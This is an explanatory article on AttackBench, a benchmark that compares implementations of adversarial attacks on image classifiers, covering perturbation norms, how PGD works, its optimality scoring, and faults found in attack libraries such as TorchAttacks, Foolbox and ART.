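# AttackBench: how faulty and inconsistent attack code affects tests of adversarial robustness

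## Why a robustness test depends on the attack software

AttackBench is a benchmark for the programs researchers use to test whether image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation. An image classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture with a small change, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that makes the model label it wrongly. An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. Researchers estimate a model's robustness by counting how often an attack on it fails, so faulty attack code can make the model seem more robust than it is.

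*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit on computation. Only a few consistently came close to the best results that all of them together could produce, and implementations of the same attack from different sources sometimes scored far apart. Researchers in Genoa, Cagliari and Montréal released AttackBench in April 2024, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in April 2025.

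Adversarial examples are older than today's neural networks. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers demonstrated them in 2004 against simple spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to produce them using a model's gradients, and almost all the attacks in AttackBench are based on that idea. Adversarial examples also exist for speech, video, text and malware detectors, but AttackBench covers only images.

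### How an attack searches

"Slightly" needs a number. To a computer, a picture is a list of brightness values, and the perturbation is the list of changes to those values. A norm turns that list into a single size. Four norms are in common use. Take a grey picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

- **ℓ0** counts the pixels that change at all. A limit of 20 lets an attack repaint any 20 pixels as strongly as it likes.
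- **ℓ1** adds up the sizes of all the changes. A limit of 20 allows an attack to turn 20 black pixels white, or to brighten 200 pixels by 0.1 each.
- **ℓ2** is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. A limit of 1 allows one black pixel to turn white, or all 10,000 to brighten by 0.01.
- **ℓ∞** is the largest single change. A limit of 8/255 lets an attack alter every pixel, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file.

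The tester picks a norm and a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attack can make and still count as successful. The choice of norm can greatly affect the measured size of a change. The two changes in the ℓ2 example have the same ℓ2 size, but their ℓ0 sizes are 1 and 10,000. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a research tool because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

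Random changes rarely turn up an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Attacks therefore use a directed search. Those in AttackBench have full access to the model and use its gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel.

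The standard example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the ℓ∞ version that Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stop Walking in Circles!*, it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original picture x, with a perturbation δ of zero. (Many versions start from a small random perturbation instead.)
2. Run the model on x + δ and compute a loss, a number that rises as the model loses confidence in the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and 2.3 when it is 10%.
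3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether more brightness would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project the result back into the allowed region: return any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
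6. Repeat from step 2 until the model mislabels the picture or the iterations run out.

Steps 3 to 5 fit in one line, where f is the model, L the loss and P the projection:

δ_new = P( δ + α · sign( ∇L( f(x + δ), y ) ) )

Suppose the perturbation limit ε is 8/255 and the step size α is 2/255. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after four steps. A fifth step would bring the total change to 10/255, so the projection reduces it to 8/255.

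Each iteration takes one forward pass through the model to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. An attack on an undefended classifier usually needs few iterations. Doldo and colleagues attacked one that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and with a perturbation budget of 4/255 the attack succeeded on the median image after three iterations. Some images take thousands, so testing defended models takes a lot of computation.

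Whoever writes or runs the code chooses the loop's loss, step size, starting point and number of iterations, and a poor choice can stall the search. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD with a fixed step often ends up alternating between two perturbations on the edge of the allowed region. Once it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same moves indefinitely, so they stop it there to save computation. A cycle proves that that run will never succeed, but another starting point, step size or loss might still have found an adversarial example within the same budget.

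### What a failed attack leaves open

The same holds for failed attacks in general, as *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains. A successful attack produces a picture that the model gets wrong, which proves that the model can be fooled on that picture. But when an attack fails, the tester can't tell from the failure alone whether no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one.

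The usual summary of a test is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly when attacked within a given budget. The true value would require the model to withstand every possible perturbation within ε, and checking them all is intractable in general. What papers report is the share of pictures that withstood the attacks somebody ran. Every picture that an attack breaks is breakable, so the error can only go one way:

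true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 pictures. Under a weak attack, it still labels 600 of them correctly, and its developers report a robust accuracy of 60%. Someone else then runs a strong attack on the same model, with the same norm and the same ε, and the model labels only 350 correctly. At least 250 of the original 600 therefore had adversarial examples within ε that the weak attack missed. The new figure of 35% is a tighter upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which could be 35%, 20% or zero.

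Ordinary accuracy on a random sample of pictures is as likely to come out a little high as a little low, and a bigger sample brings it closer to the truth. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that attack-based estimates lack this property because they are biased towards making the model look safer than it is. If the attack is weak, testing it on a million pictures makes the estimate very precise, but still too high.

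Running several attacks helps if the tester combines their results picture by picture. Goodfellow's smallest example has two pictures and two attacks, each of which breaks a different picture. Each attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 50%, so reporting only the "worst" attack also gives 50%. An adversary who can try both attacks breaks both pictures, which reduces the accuracy to zero. With more pictures and more attacks, the gap can approach 100 percentage points. Even a generally poor attack can help. In the invented model above, if the weak attack broke 20 of the 350 pictures that survived the strong one, the combined bound would fall to 33%.

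Certified methods, by contrast, give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no adversarial example exists within ε of a given picture. If such proofs covered 200 of the 1,000 pictures, the invented model's true robust accuracy would lie between 20% and 35%. Certified lower bounds are often far below the true value, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind, so *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, relies only on upper bounds from attacks.

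So the result of a robustness test depends mostly on the quality of the attack, and an attack can fail for different reasons. The algorithm may be poor, the code may contain a mistake, or a good algorithm may be run with a bad step size or too few iterations, which *RobustBench* lists among the ways to make a model look more robust than it is. All three can produce a reassuringly high robust accuracy, and the cause can't be identified from that number alone. Carlini and colleagues think the problem is common: "Very often attacks only fail because of a (correctable) error" in how people apply them. NIST likewise describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

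### Two kinds of attack and two scores that do not match

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. The tester sets a limit ε in advance, and the attack tries to cause a misclassification by maximising the loss over perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, so it minimises ‖δ‖ subject to the model giving a wrong label and needs no preset ε.

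The second problem is harder to solve with a gradient method, because the label changes abruptly and has no useful slope. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a well-known minimum-norm attack, instead minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a smooth loss, and repeats the search with different weights. DeepFool, another minimum-norm attack, treats the network as linear around the current image and uses that approximation to construct the perturbation.

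Researchers have usually scored the two kinds of attack differently. For fixed-budget attacks, they report the attack success rate at one ε. This rate is the share of test images that the model misclassifies after the attack, including those it already got wrong, and it equals one minus the robust accuracy. For minimum-norm attacks, they report the mean or median size of the perturbations. The median is the budget at which the success rate reaches 50%.

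The success rate at a fixed perturbation size and the median perturbation size measure different things, and neither can be worked out from the other. Suppose one paper reports that attack A succeeds on 70% of pictures at ε = 8/255, and another reports that attack B has a median of 5/255 on the same model. A's median must be at most 8/255, but it could be above or below 5/255. B's success rate at 8/255 must be at least 50%, but it could be above or below 70%. A reader therefore can't tell from these two results which attack is stronger.

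Converting both to the same measure would not fully solve the problem, because one attack can do better at small budgets and the other at large ones. A single number can also hide failures. An attack that finds nothing on 40% of pictures can have the same median as one that always succeeds, because the median depends only on the halfway point. Cinà and colleagues note that neither score shows whether an attack keeps succeeding as the budget grows, and that an attack that still fails when it can change the picture almost without limit is probably faulty. AttackBench therefore scores attacks over a range of budgets.

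### Libraries and the case for a common test

Many researchers take their attacks from a library, a package that offers many attacks through one interface, rather than use the code that an attack's inventors released. Few write attack code from scratch. The inventors' code often suits only the experiments in their own paper, whereas a library lets a tester swap one attack for another by changing a line or two. Carlini and colleagues point to two libraries, CleverHans and Foolbox, as aids to evaluation.

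AttackBench tests these two libraries and four more: AdvLib, ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox), TorchAttacks and DeepRobust. It also tests the attack inventors' own code where available. Two of the benchmark's authors, Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed, wrote AdvLib, which is a possible conflict of interest when AdvLib does well.

Attack libraries are convenient, but they mean that the name of an attack no longer identifies a single program. The fast gradient sign method, an early one-step attack, exists in five of the six libraries. Each version is a programmer's interpretation of the published algorithm, with that programmer's default settings and possibly mistakes. Readers who see only "we tested the model with PGD" in a paper therefore can't tell which version or settings were used.

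Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench in response to three inconsistencies in how researchers compare attacks. One is that papers test their attacks on different models and report different metrics. Some report the success rate at a chosen perturbation limit ε and others report the median perturbation size, so their results cannot be compared directly.

Library developers have rewritten many attacks without checking that the new code performs like the original, and some of it is faulty. If a paper compares a new attack with a faulty copy of an old one, the new attack's advantage looks larger than it is. A defence tested with the same faulty copy looks stronger than it is. The follow-up paper *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that such comparisons can lead people to deploy models "with a false sense of security".

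The last reason is unequal computation. An attack that searches for longer tends to find more adversarial examples, so a fair comparison must give every attack the same amount of computation. Matching iteration counts does not ensure this, because two papers can both report "1,000 iterations" when one allowed five times as many passes through the model as the other. A plain attack uses two passes per iteration, one forward and one backward, so 1,000 iterations take 2,000 passes. An attack that restarts from five different points, with 1,000 iterations each time, uses 10,000. Other attacks use extra passes to tune their own settings. Most versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, default to several runs of 10,000 steps each.

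## How AttackBench compares attacks

AttackBench allows each attack at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. For each image it records the smallest successful perturbation. An attack scores well if its perturbations are close to the smallest that any of the tested attacks found.

### Images, models and attacks

The images come from two public collections. Cinà and colleagues use the whole CIFAR-10 test set, which contains 10,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, and a random sample of 5,000 images from ImageNet. The software identifies each image by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so anyone who adds an attack later can check that they are using the same images.

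There are nine models. Two have no defence, one for each collection. Most of the others rely on adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while training it and teach it to label the attacked images correctly. The four defended CIFAR-10 models are:

- a certified defence by Zhang and colleagues, which trains the network so that its robustness is easier to prove;
- confidence-calibrated adversarial training by Stutz and colleagues, which aims to resist kinds of attack that the model did not meet in training;
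- k-winners-take-all by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero;
- adversarial training by Wang and colleagues with extra images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

For ImageNet there are three adversarially trained models, by the groups of Wong, Salman and Debenedetti.

Cinà and colleagues chose k-winners-take-all because it causes gradient masking, which means that its gradients are a poor guide for an attack even though the model isn't robust. Attacks that don't use gradients can break it, so a gradient-based attack's poor result on this model reflects a limit of the attack.

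Of the 102 implementations, 6 are for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. A program that supports several norms counts once for each, so AdvLib's version of FMN, a minimum-norm attack, accounts for four of the 102. All 102 ran on the five CIFAR-10 models, which makes 510 experiments. To save computation on ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues dropped some attacks that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. They ran the remaining 35 on four models, which makes another 140. The total is 650, but they report 815 and don't account for the other 165.

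Cinà and colleagues did not change the attacks' code and used the default settings, partly to avoid weakening an attack by configuring it badly. A low score can therefore come from poor defaults as well as from a weak algorithm. The Carlini–Wagner attack is an exception, because its default runs would far exceed the limit of 2,000 passes. They shortened these runs so that the whole attack, including its repeats with different weights, stays within the limit.

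### How the wrapper enforces the limit

Stopping an attack after 2,000 passes would normally mean editing its code, which could introduce new mistakes. AttackBench instead puts a layer of software, a wrapper, around the model:

1. Before an attack starts on an image, the wrapper sets that image's count to zero.
2. It adds one to the count for every forward pass and one for every backward pass. Attacks usually process images in batches, and some images reach the limit before others, so each has its own count.
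3. It keeps the best adversarial example so far, meaning the one with the smallest perturbation.
4. Once the count reaches 2,000, it replaces the model's prediction with the correct label and the gradient with zeros. The attack's code can run to its normal end without crashing, but it makes no more progress.
5. At the end, AttackBench uses the example that the wrapper kept, even if the attack returned a different one.

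The last step makes some attacks look better than they would in ordinary use. Pintor and colleagues previously showed that some implementations return the last perturbation they tried, even if an earlier one was better. AttackBench corrects this, but someone who runs the same code without the wrapper gets the worse result.

Attacks divide the 2,000 passes differently. Under ℓ1 on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, FMN used 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, while ART's version of EAD, another minimum-norm attack, used 334 and 1,665. The limit also excludes work outside the model. For ℓ∞ on the same model, the Foolbox and AdvLib versions of PGD each made 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but the listed run times were 727 seconds for Foolbox and 261 seconds for AdvLib. Because run times depend on the machine, Cinà and colleagues report them separately and leave them out of the score.

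### Finding the smallest perturbation with a fixed-budget attack

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD is not designed to find a perturbation smaller than its given budget ε. To compare it with minimum-norm attacks, AttackBench runs it repeatedly with different budgets. The first run uses a budget of 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 or 1/255 for ℓ∞. AttackBench then doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has found a budget that fails and a larger one that works, each further run uses the midpoint between them.

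Take an image on which an ℓ∞ attack succeeds only when ε is at least 5.3/255. In units of 1/255, the ten runs go as follows:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 5.375 | 5.3125 |
| Succeeds? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

The search ends within about 0.01/255 of the right answer. All ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 200, enough for 100 iterations of a plain attack. AdvLib's PGD fits this pattern, with 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but some other attacks don't. The one-step fast gradient sign method should need one backward pass per run, yet Cinà and colleagues list 20, which suggests twenty runs.

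The search puts fixed-budget attacks at some disadvantage. A tester who cares only about ε = 8/255 would spend all 2,000 passes there, but AttackBench spends most of them on other budgets. Restarts make this worse. ART's version of APGD restarts by default and can run out of passes before it reaches the smaller budgets. The search also affects run time because each image soon needs its own ε, and according to Cinà and colleagues, only AdvLib's fixed-budget attacks accept a different ε for each image in a batch.

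### From perturbation sizes to a score

After these runs, AttackBench has one number for every image and attack: d, the size of the smallest successful perturbation. It is zero if the model already mislabels the image, and infinite if the attack never succeeds. The robustness evaluation curve of attack a follows directly:

ρ_a(ε) = share of images with d_a > ε

At ε = 0 this is the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on unmodified images, written simply as ρ. The curve falls as the budget grows, and it falls faster for a better attack. A good attack therefore has a small area under its curve:

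AUREC_a(ε0) = ∫ ρ_a(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε0

For comparison, AttackBench constructs an imaginary best attack, a*, by taking the smallest d that any tested attack found for each image. The upper limit ε0 is the budget at which the curve of a* reaches zero. Local optimality then compares the area above the attack's curve with the area above the reference curve, both inside a box of height ρ and width ε0:

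LO_a = ( ρ · ε0 − AUREC_a(ε0) ) / ( ρ · ε0 − AUREC_a*(ε0) )

An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial examples within ε0 scores 0. In the AAAI version of the formula, Cinà and colleagues print ρ(ε0) instead of ρ. This must be a mistake, because robust accuracy at ε0 is zero for the reference attack, so the box would have zero area. Their text makes clear that they mean clean accuracy.

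Suppose the best known perturbations for five images have sizes 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and attack A finds perturbations of sizes 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6. The model already mislabels the first image, so its clean accuracy is 80%. The largest of the best known sizes is 4, so ε0 = 4.

| Perturbation budget ε | Robust accuracy, best known | Robust accuracy, attack A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 1 | 80% | 80% |
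| 1 to just under 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 to just under 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 to just under 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 0% | 20% |

The area under the reference curve is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.0. For attack A it is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.4. The area of the box is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so A's local optimality is (3.2 − 2.4) / (3.2 − 2.0) = 0.67. Testing only at ε = 1 would have shown no difference between A and the best known result, even though the gap at ε = 2 is 20 percentage points.

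More simply, the area is the average perturbation size, with any size above ε0 counted as ε0. For attack A, that is the average of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4, which is again 2.4. The area would be the same if A had failed on the last image instead of needing a perturbation of 6.

It also means that one very resistant image can change every score, because it determines ε0. If the smallest successful perturbation for the last image were 10, and A still found none within that limit, the box would grow to 8.0 and the two areas to 3.2 and 3.6. A's score would be 4.4 / 4.8 = 0.92, even though its results on the other four images would be unchanged. High scores can therefore hide differences at the small budgets that testers usually care about.

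Global optimality is the plain average of local optimality over the M models tested:

GO_a = ( LO_a on model 1 + … + LO_a on model M ) / M

Cinà and colleagues average each attack's score over several models so that an attack can't rank highly by doing well on just one. For example, AdvLib's version of FAB, a minimum-norm attack, scored between 74% and 90% under ℓ1 on four of the CIFAR-10 models but only 2% on k-winners-take-all, which lowered its average to 67%. The attack still fooled that model on 96% of images, but with perturbations much larger than necessary.

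### High scores for attacks that did nothing

An attack that leaves every image unchanged should score zero for local optimality, because its curve stays at clean accuracy and the area under it is as large as possible. TorchAttacks' version of APGD behaved this way. Cinà and colleagues list it with one forward pass and no backward pass, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 model was 5.2%, which is the share of images the model gets wrong without any attack. Yet its listed local optimality there is 66%, and its scores in the other tests where it did nothing range from 56% to 71%.

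Some attacks that fooled the same model on nearly every image scored lower under the same norm, ℓ∞:

| Implementation | Success rate | Local optimality |
|---|---|---|
| TorchAttacks APGD | 5.2% | 66.0% |
| AdvLib Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 61.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method, five libraries | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| ART Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 42.3% |
| ART Brendel–Bethge | 10.3% | 0.5% |

When Cinà and colleagues gave the attacks one image at a time instead of 128, TorchAttacks' APGD did about as well as the best versions of APGD, which scored 98.5%. Its failure therefore has something to do with batches. That explains why the attack did nothing, but not why it still scored 66%.

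Cinà and colleagues don't explain the score. The scoring software may draw the curve wrongly, by joining an attack's last success to zero robust accuracy at ε0 with a straight line. For an attack that did nothing, the line would slope from clean accuracy down to zero, and the area under it would be half the box. If the area under the reference curve is a quarter of the box, the score would be 0.5 / 0.75 = 67%. With this error, the score could never be below 50%, which fits the published range.

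It would also explain the last row of the table. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the model mislabels and works back towards the original. A few successes with perturbations larger than ε0 would keep its curve flat across the whole box, and its score would be close to zero, as it should be. But this is only an inference from the published numbers, and confirming it would require checking the scoring code.

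The problem affects at least one other attack. Cinà and colleagues report that TorchAttacks' FAB crashes under ℓ1 because its code doesn't handle that norm. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5%, again no better than no attack. Its scores on the five CIFAR-10 models nevertheless average 57.6%. Foolbox's PGD succeeded on every image under ℓ1 and averaged 55.6%. Cinà and colleagues list Foolbox's PGD, but not TorchAttacks' FAB, among the five worst attacks for that norm.

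The order of the lower ranks is therefore unreliable, because a score of 60% can come from a mediocre attack or from one that never ran. Readers have to check the success rate and the number of passes to tell which. The top ranks are more reliable because most attacks there succeed on nearly every image, so the software can get little of the curve wrong. VFGA may be an exception, since it came third for ℓ0 on ImageNet with a global optimality of 71.2% but succeeded on only 63.6% of images.

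### Why scores can change without a new test

Even a correct score measures an attack's distance from the best results found so far. The true smallest perturbation for an image may be smaller, but if every attack misses it, no attack's score drops. The strength of this reference depends on which attacks contribute to it. For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 it combines 42 implementations, but for ℓ0 only six, which are versions of five attacks. On ImageNet, no norm has more than ten implementations. A score of 95% for ℓ0 is therefore weaker evidence that an attack is close to the true minimum than the same score for ℓ2.

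An attack's score can also fall when someone adds a better attack. Suppose a new attack breaks the third and fourth images of the earlier example with perturbations of 1 and 2, instead of 2 and 3. The area under the reference curve falls from 2.0 to 1.6, and attack A's score drops from 0.67 to 0.50, although A hasn't changed. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore give its date.

Nobody needs to rerun the old attacks when this happens. A contributor can submit a file of perturbation sizes, and AttackBench recalculates every score from the stored results. But because the models and test images are public, a contributor could tune an attack to them or even build the answers into its code. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest checking entries on a hidden set of images.

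### The leaderboard and the software package

The rankings are on a public website, which Cinà and colleagues described in July 2025 as continuously updated. A Python package, attackbenchlib, had reached version 1.0.9 by June 2026. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, describes the package as a modular version of the framework that is easier to use. A few lines of code load a model, run an attack on a chosen number of images and print the attack's success rate.

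The package doesn't cover everything in the paper. Its table of 18 supported attacks omits σ-zero, the top-ranked ℓ0 attack, and VFGA. An earlier alpha version from Cinà and colleagues has the same 18. Users must install AdvLib separately, and DeepRobust works only with Python 3.9, an old version. Trebiani and colleagues mark TorchAttacks' APGD as implemented but don't warn about the runs in which it did nothing.

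## Why the same attack gives different results in different libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can score differently because one contains a coding error, because their default settings differ, or because one makes more passes through the model at each step. If the algorithm is weak, every correct implementation should do badly. The surest way to separate these causes is to change one thing at a time, for example by running both programs with the same settings. Cinà and colleagues report no such experiments, but their tables allow some indirect checks. A gap that appears under only one norm suggests a fault in the code for that norm, and the pass counts show how much searching each program did.

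### Errors that stop a program

In the April 2024 version of their paper, Cinà and colleagues list five faulty implementations:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes if it lacks a mislabelled starting image for even one picture.
- TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- TorchAttacks' FAB doesn't handle the ℓ1 norm.
- Foolbox's FMN crashes under ℓ0 during the projection step, when it tries to read past the end of a list.
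- ART's version of JSMA, an early attack that changes only a few pixels, lacks a feature.

The JSMA entry describes something the library lacks, so the list contains only four errors. In the AAAI version, Cinà and colleagues still say there are five but describe only three, leaving out FAB and JSMA. Their account of the DeepFool error is also puzzling because it mentions the label 10, while programmers normally number CIFAR-10's ten classes from 0 to 9. They may mean the last class.

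Four of the five programs have no scores and are not among the 102 implementations. The fifth, TorchAttacks' FAB, produced results under ℓ1. A crash that produces no result does little harm to a robustness test, because the tester has nothing to misread.

It is unclear which of these errors the libraries have since fixed. Trebiani and colleagues mark TorchAttacks' DeepFool and Foolbox's FMN as implemented in their package, and the original Brendel–Bethge code as not available. These marks show only whether the package can call a program, which may still be faulty. It is therefore worth testing the installed version of any of the five on a few images before using it.

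### Failures without an error message

TorchAttacks' FAB had no effect under ℓ1 on the undefended CIFAR-10 model. It was also ineffective on the other four CIFAR-10 models, where its success rate was within about a percentage point of each model's ordinary error rate.

TorchAttacks' FAB apparently ran its whole search without producing a usable perturbation, though Cinà and colleagues call this a crash. It used 311 forward and 1,544 backward passes per image, exactly as many as the original FAB, which succeeded on 94% of images. Under ℓ∞ on the same model, both versions succeeded on every image and scored 97.7%, so a tester who had checked the library's FAB only under ℓ∞ would have had no reason to distrust it.

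Foolbox's FMN shows how much can depend on the norm. These are the local optimality scores of three implementations on the adversarially trained model by Wang and colleagues:

| Norm | Original FMN | AdvLib FMN | Foolbox FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 78.0% | 78.4% | crashes |
| ℓ1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| ℓ2 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 48.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |

The ℓ2 gap also appears on two other models. Foolbox's FMN reaches 66.2% on the undefended model, compared with 97.6% for the original, and 62.4% on the model by Stutz and colleagues, compared with 93.9%. Since the same library does well under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the most likely cause is a mistake or an unsuitable default specific to ℓ2. Cinà and colleagues don't explain this gap or include it among the five errors they report.

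### What an unlimited budget can reveal

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended giving an attack an unlimited perturbation budget and checking that it succeeds on every image. This is a simple way to catch an attack like TorchAttacks' ℓ1 FAB.

With no limit on the perturbation size ε, an attack can replace the whole picture. Suppose it turns every picture into the same grey square, and the model labels that square "frog". Every picture of something else is now an adversarial example, and for the frogs the attack can use any image that the model labels differently. This works however robust the model is. If an attack still fails on some images, the cause is a coding error, bad settings, too little computation or misleading gradients from the model.

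Cinà and colleagues use the check and record each attack's success rate at ε = ∞. They write that a rate "different from zero" means someone applied the attack incorrectly, but they must mean different from 100%.

The check exposes several other failures in their tables. DeepRobust's PGD succeeded on only 9.5% of images under ℓ2 on Wang and colleagues' model, which mislabels 7.6% without any attack. Under ℓ∞, the library's PGD succeeded on every image. Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack used 634 forward passes and no backward passes under ℓ2 on the undefended model, and succeeded on 5.4% of images. It probably never got past searching for starting images. Foolbox's version seems to continue where the original code crashes, and to return nothing useful.

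A 100% success rate is weak evidence that an attack works well. Under ℓ2, Foolbox's FMN fooled Wang and colleagues' model every time but scored only 48%, because its perturbations were needlessly large. AdvLib's ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image against Stutz and colleagues' model but scored 0.6%. At a realistic budget such as 8/255, attacks like these could fail on many images. To catch them, a tester has to compare their perturbation sizes with those from another implementation.

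Failing the check doesn't prove that the code is wrong either. AttackBench limits the number of passes even when ε is unlimited, so a sound attack that needs many passes can reach the limit before it succeeds.

### Five starts instead of one

The best-known gap in AttackBench is between versions of APGD, a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original has a global optimality of 90.9% and ART's version has 25.6%. Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and attribute the gap to ART's restarts. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points, while the original and AdvLib use one.

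This is plausible. If every start took the 200 or so passes meant for each value of ε, five starts would take 1,000 passes for each value, and two values would use up the limit of 2,000. For the earlier example of an image that an ℓ∞ attack can break only at 5.3/255 or above, the search would fail at 1/255 and 2/255 and then stop, and AttackBench would record that the attack never succeeded.

If that happened, ART's version should have used nearly all of its passes. The original did. On the undefended model it averaged 1,896 passes, which is 94.8% of 2,000, and 94.8% is also that model's clean accuracy. So it seems to have skipped the images that the model already mislabelled and spent the full 2,000 on each of the others. Its average on Wang and colleagues' model was 1,850, which fits the same pattern. ART's results are less uniform:

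| Norm and model | Original's score | ART's score | ART's success rate | ART's passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, undefended | 96% | 12% | 100% | 1,501 |
| ℓ1, Wang and colleagues | 97% | 3% | 94% | 1,580 |
| ℓ2, undefended | 97.9% | 95.8% | 100% | 995 |
| ℓ2, Wang and colleagues | 96.0% | 54.3% | 99.3% | 1,356 |
| ℓ∞, undefended | 99.0% | 93.2% | 99.7% | 1,897 |
| ℓ∞, Wang and colleagues | 98.4% | 63.5% | 88.8% | 1,854 |

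Under ℓ∞, the pass counts support the explanation, because ART's version used as many passes as the original and so reached the limit. It lost little on the undefended model, where small budgets often work and the search has few early failures. On the robust model, the search goes through more failures first, and each one can use up five full starts. The true gap there may be larger than the gap in scores, because TorchAttacks' APGD, which did nothing, got 63.2% on the same model.

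Even so, the simple calculation overstates the number of passes used. Few images should be breakable at 2/255 on an adversarially trained model, yet ART's version succeeded on 88.8%. Most searches must therefore have got past the second value of ε, so each start probably took fewer than 200 passes. ART's code also makes about two forward passes for each backward pass, while the original makes about one. On Wang and colleagues' model, it computed 611 gradients per image under ℓ∞, against 915 for the original, so it would be at a disadvantage even with a single start.

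The explanation fits ℓ1 less well, although Cinà and colleagues offer it for that norm. On the undefended model, ART's version used 395 fewer passes on average than the original, so many of its searches must have ended before the limit. Some images may have run out of passes while others stopped early, but we can't tell from the averages.

Part of the ℓ1 gap may come from a difference in algorithms. The score of 90.9% is for APGD-ℓ1, which Croce and Hein designed for that norm and published a year after the original APGD. ART's code may follow the older, general method. The labels in the tables don't show whether it does, because AdvLib's ℓ1 version is also labelled just "APGD".

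AdvLib's results also show that the number of starts doesn't explain all the differences between libraries. Its version uses one start, like the original, but its five ℓ1 scores average about 81%, compared with 90.9% for the original. In their 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 90.9% to AdvLib.

ART's default of five starts can only help a tester who attacks at a single ε with no limit on passes, so it is not a bug. It hurts the attack in AttackBench because all the starts and all the values of ε share one limit on passes. ART's low ℓ∞ score on robust models is therefore at least partly due to the protocol, but the cause of its ℓ1 score is still unknown. Rerunning ART's version with one start would show how much of each gap the default explains, but Cinà and colleagues don't report such a run in the original paper or the follow-up.

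### Paying twice for a gradient

Some code does the right calculation in a wasteful way. FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack both compare two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each class before it converts them into probabilities. They need the gradient of the difference between the correct class's logit z_y and a rival's logit z_r. Cinà and colleagues found code for both attacks that computes the two gradients separately and then subtracts them. It could subtract the logits first and compute one gradient, because the results are equal:

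∇(z_y − z_r) = ∇z_y − ∇z_r

The second backward pass cuts the number of steps that fit within AttackBench's limit from 1,000 to 666.

ART's version of the Carlini–Wagner attack shows how such extra passes can weaken an attack. Under ℓ2 on the undefended model, it used 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes and scored 84.8%, while CleverHans' version used 1,000 of each and scored 95.5%. On Wang and colleagues' model, ART's version succeeded on only 61.2% of images, against 99.2% for CleverHans'. ART's code made about three backward passes for every forward one, so the double calculation can't account for all of the extra backward passes. The two versions' settings may also differ.

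FAB is less affected. Its original implementation makes about five backward passes for every forward pass, but it still scored 97.7% under ℓ∞ on the undefended model.

### An unexplained gap on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the original APGD performs worse than AdvLib's version. Cinà and colleagues report a global optimality of 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞ for the original, compared with 95.9% and 97% for AdvLib's. They note that the original uses cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib defaults to the difference of logits ratio (DLR).

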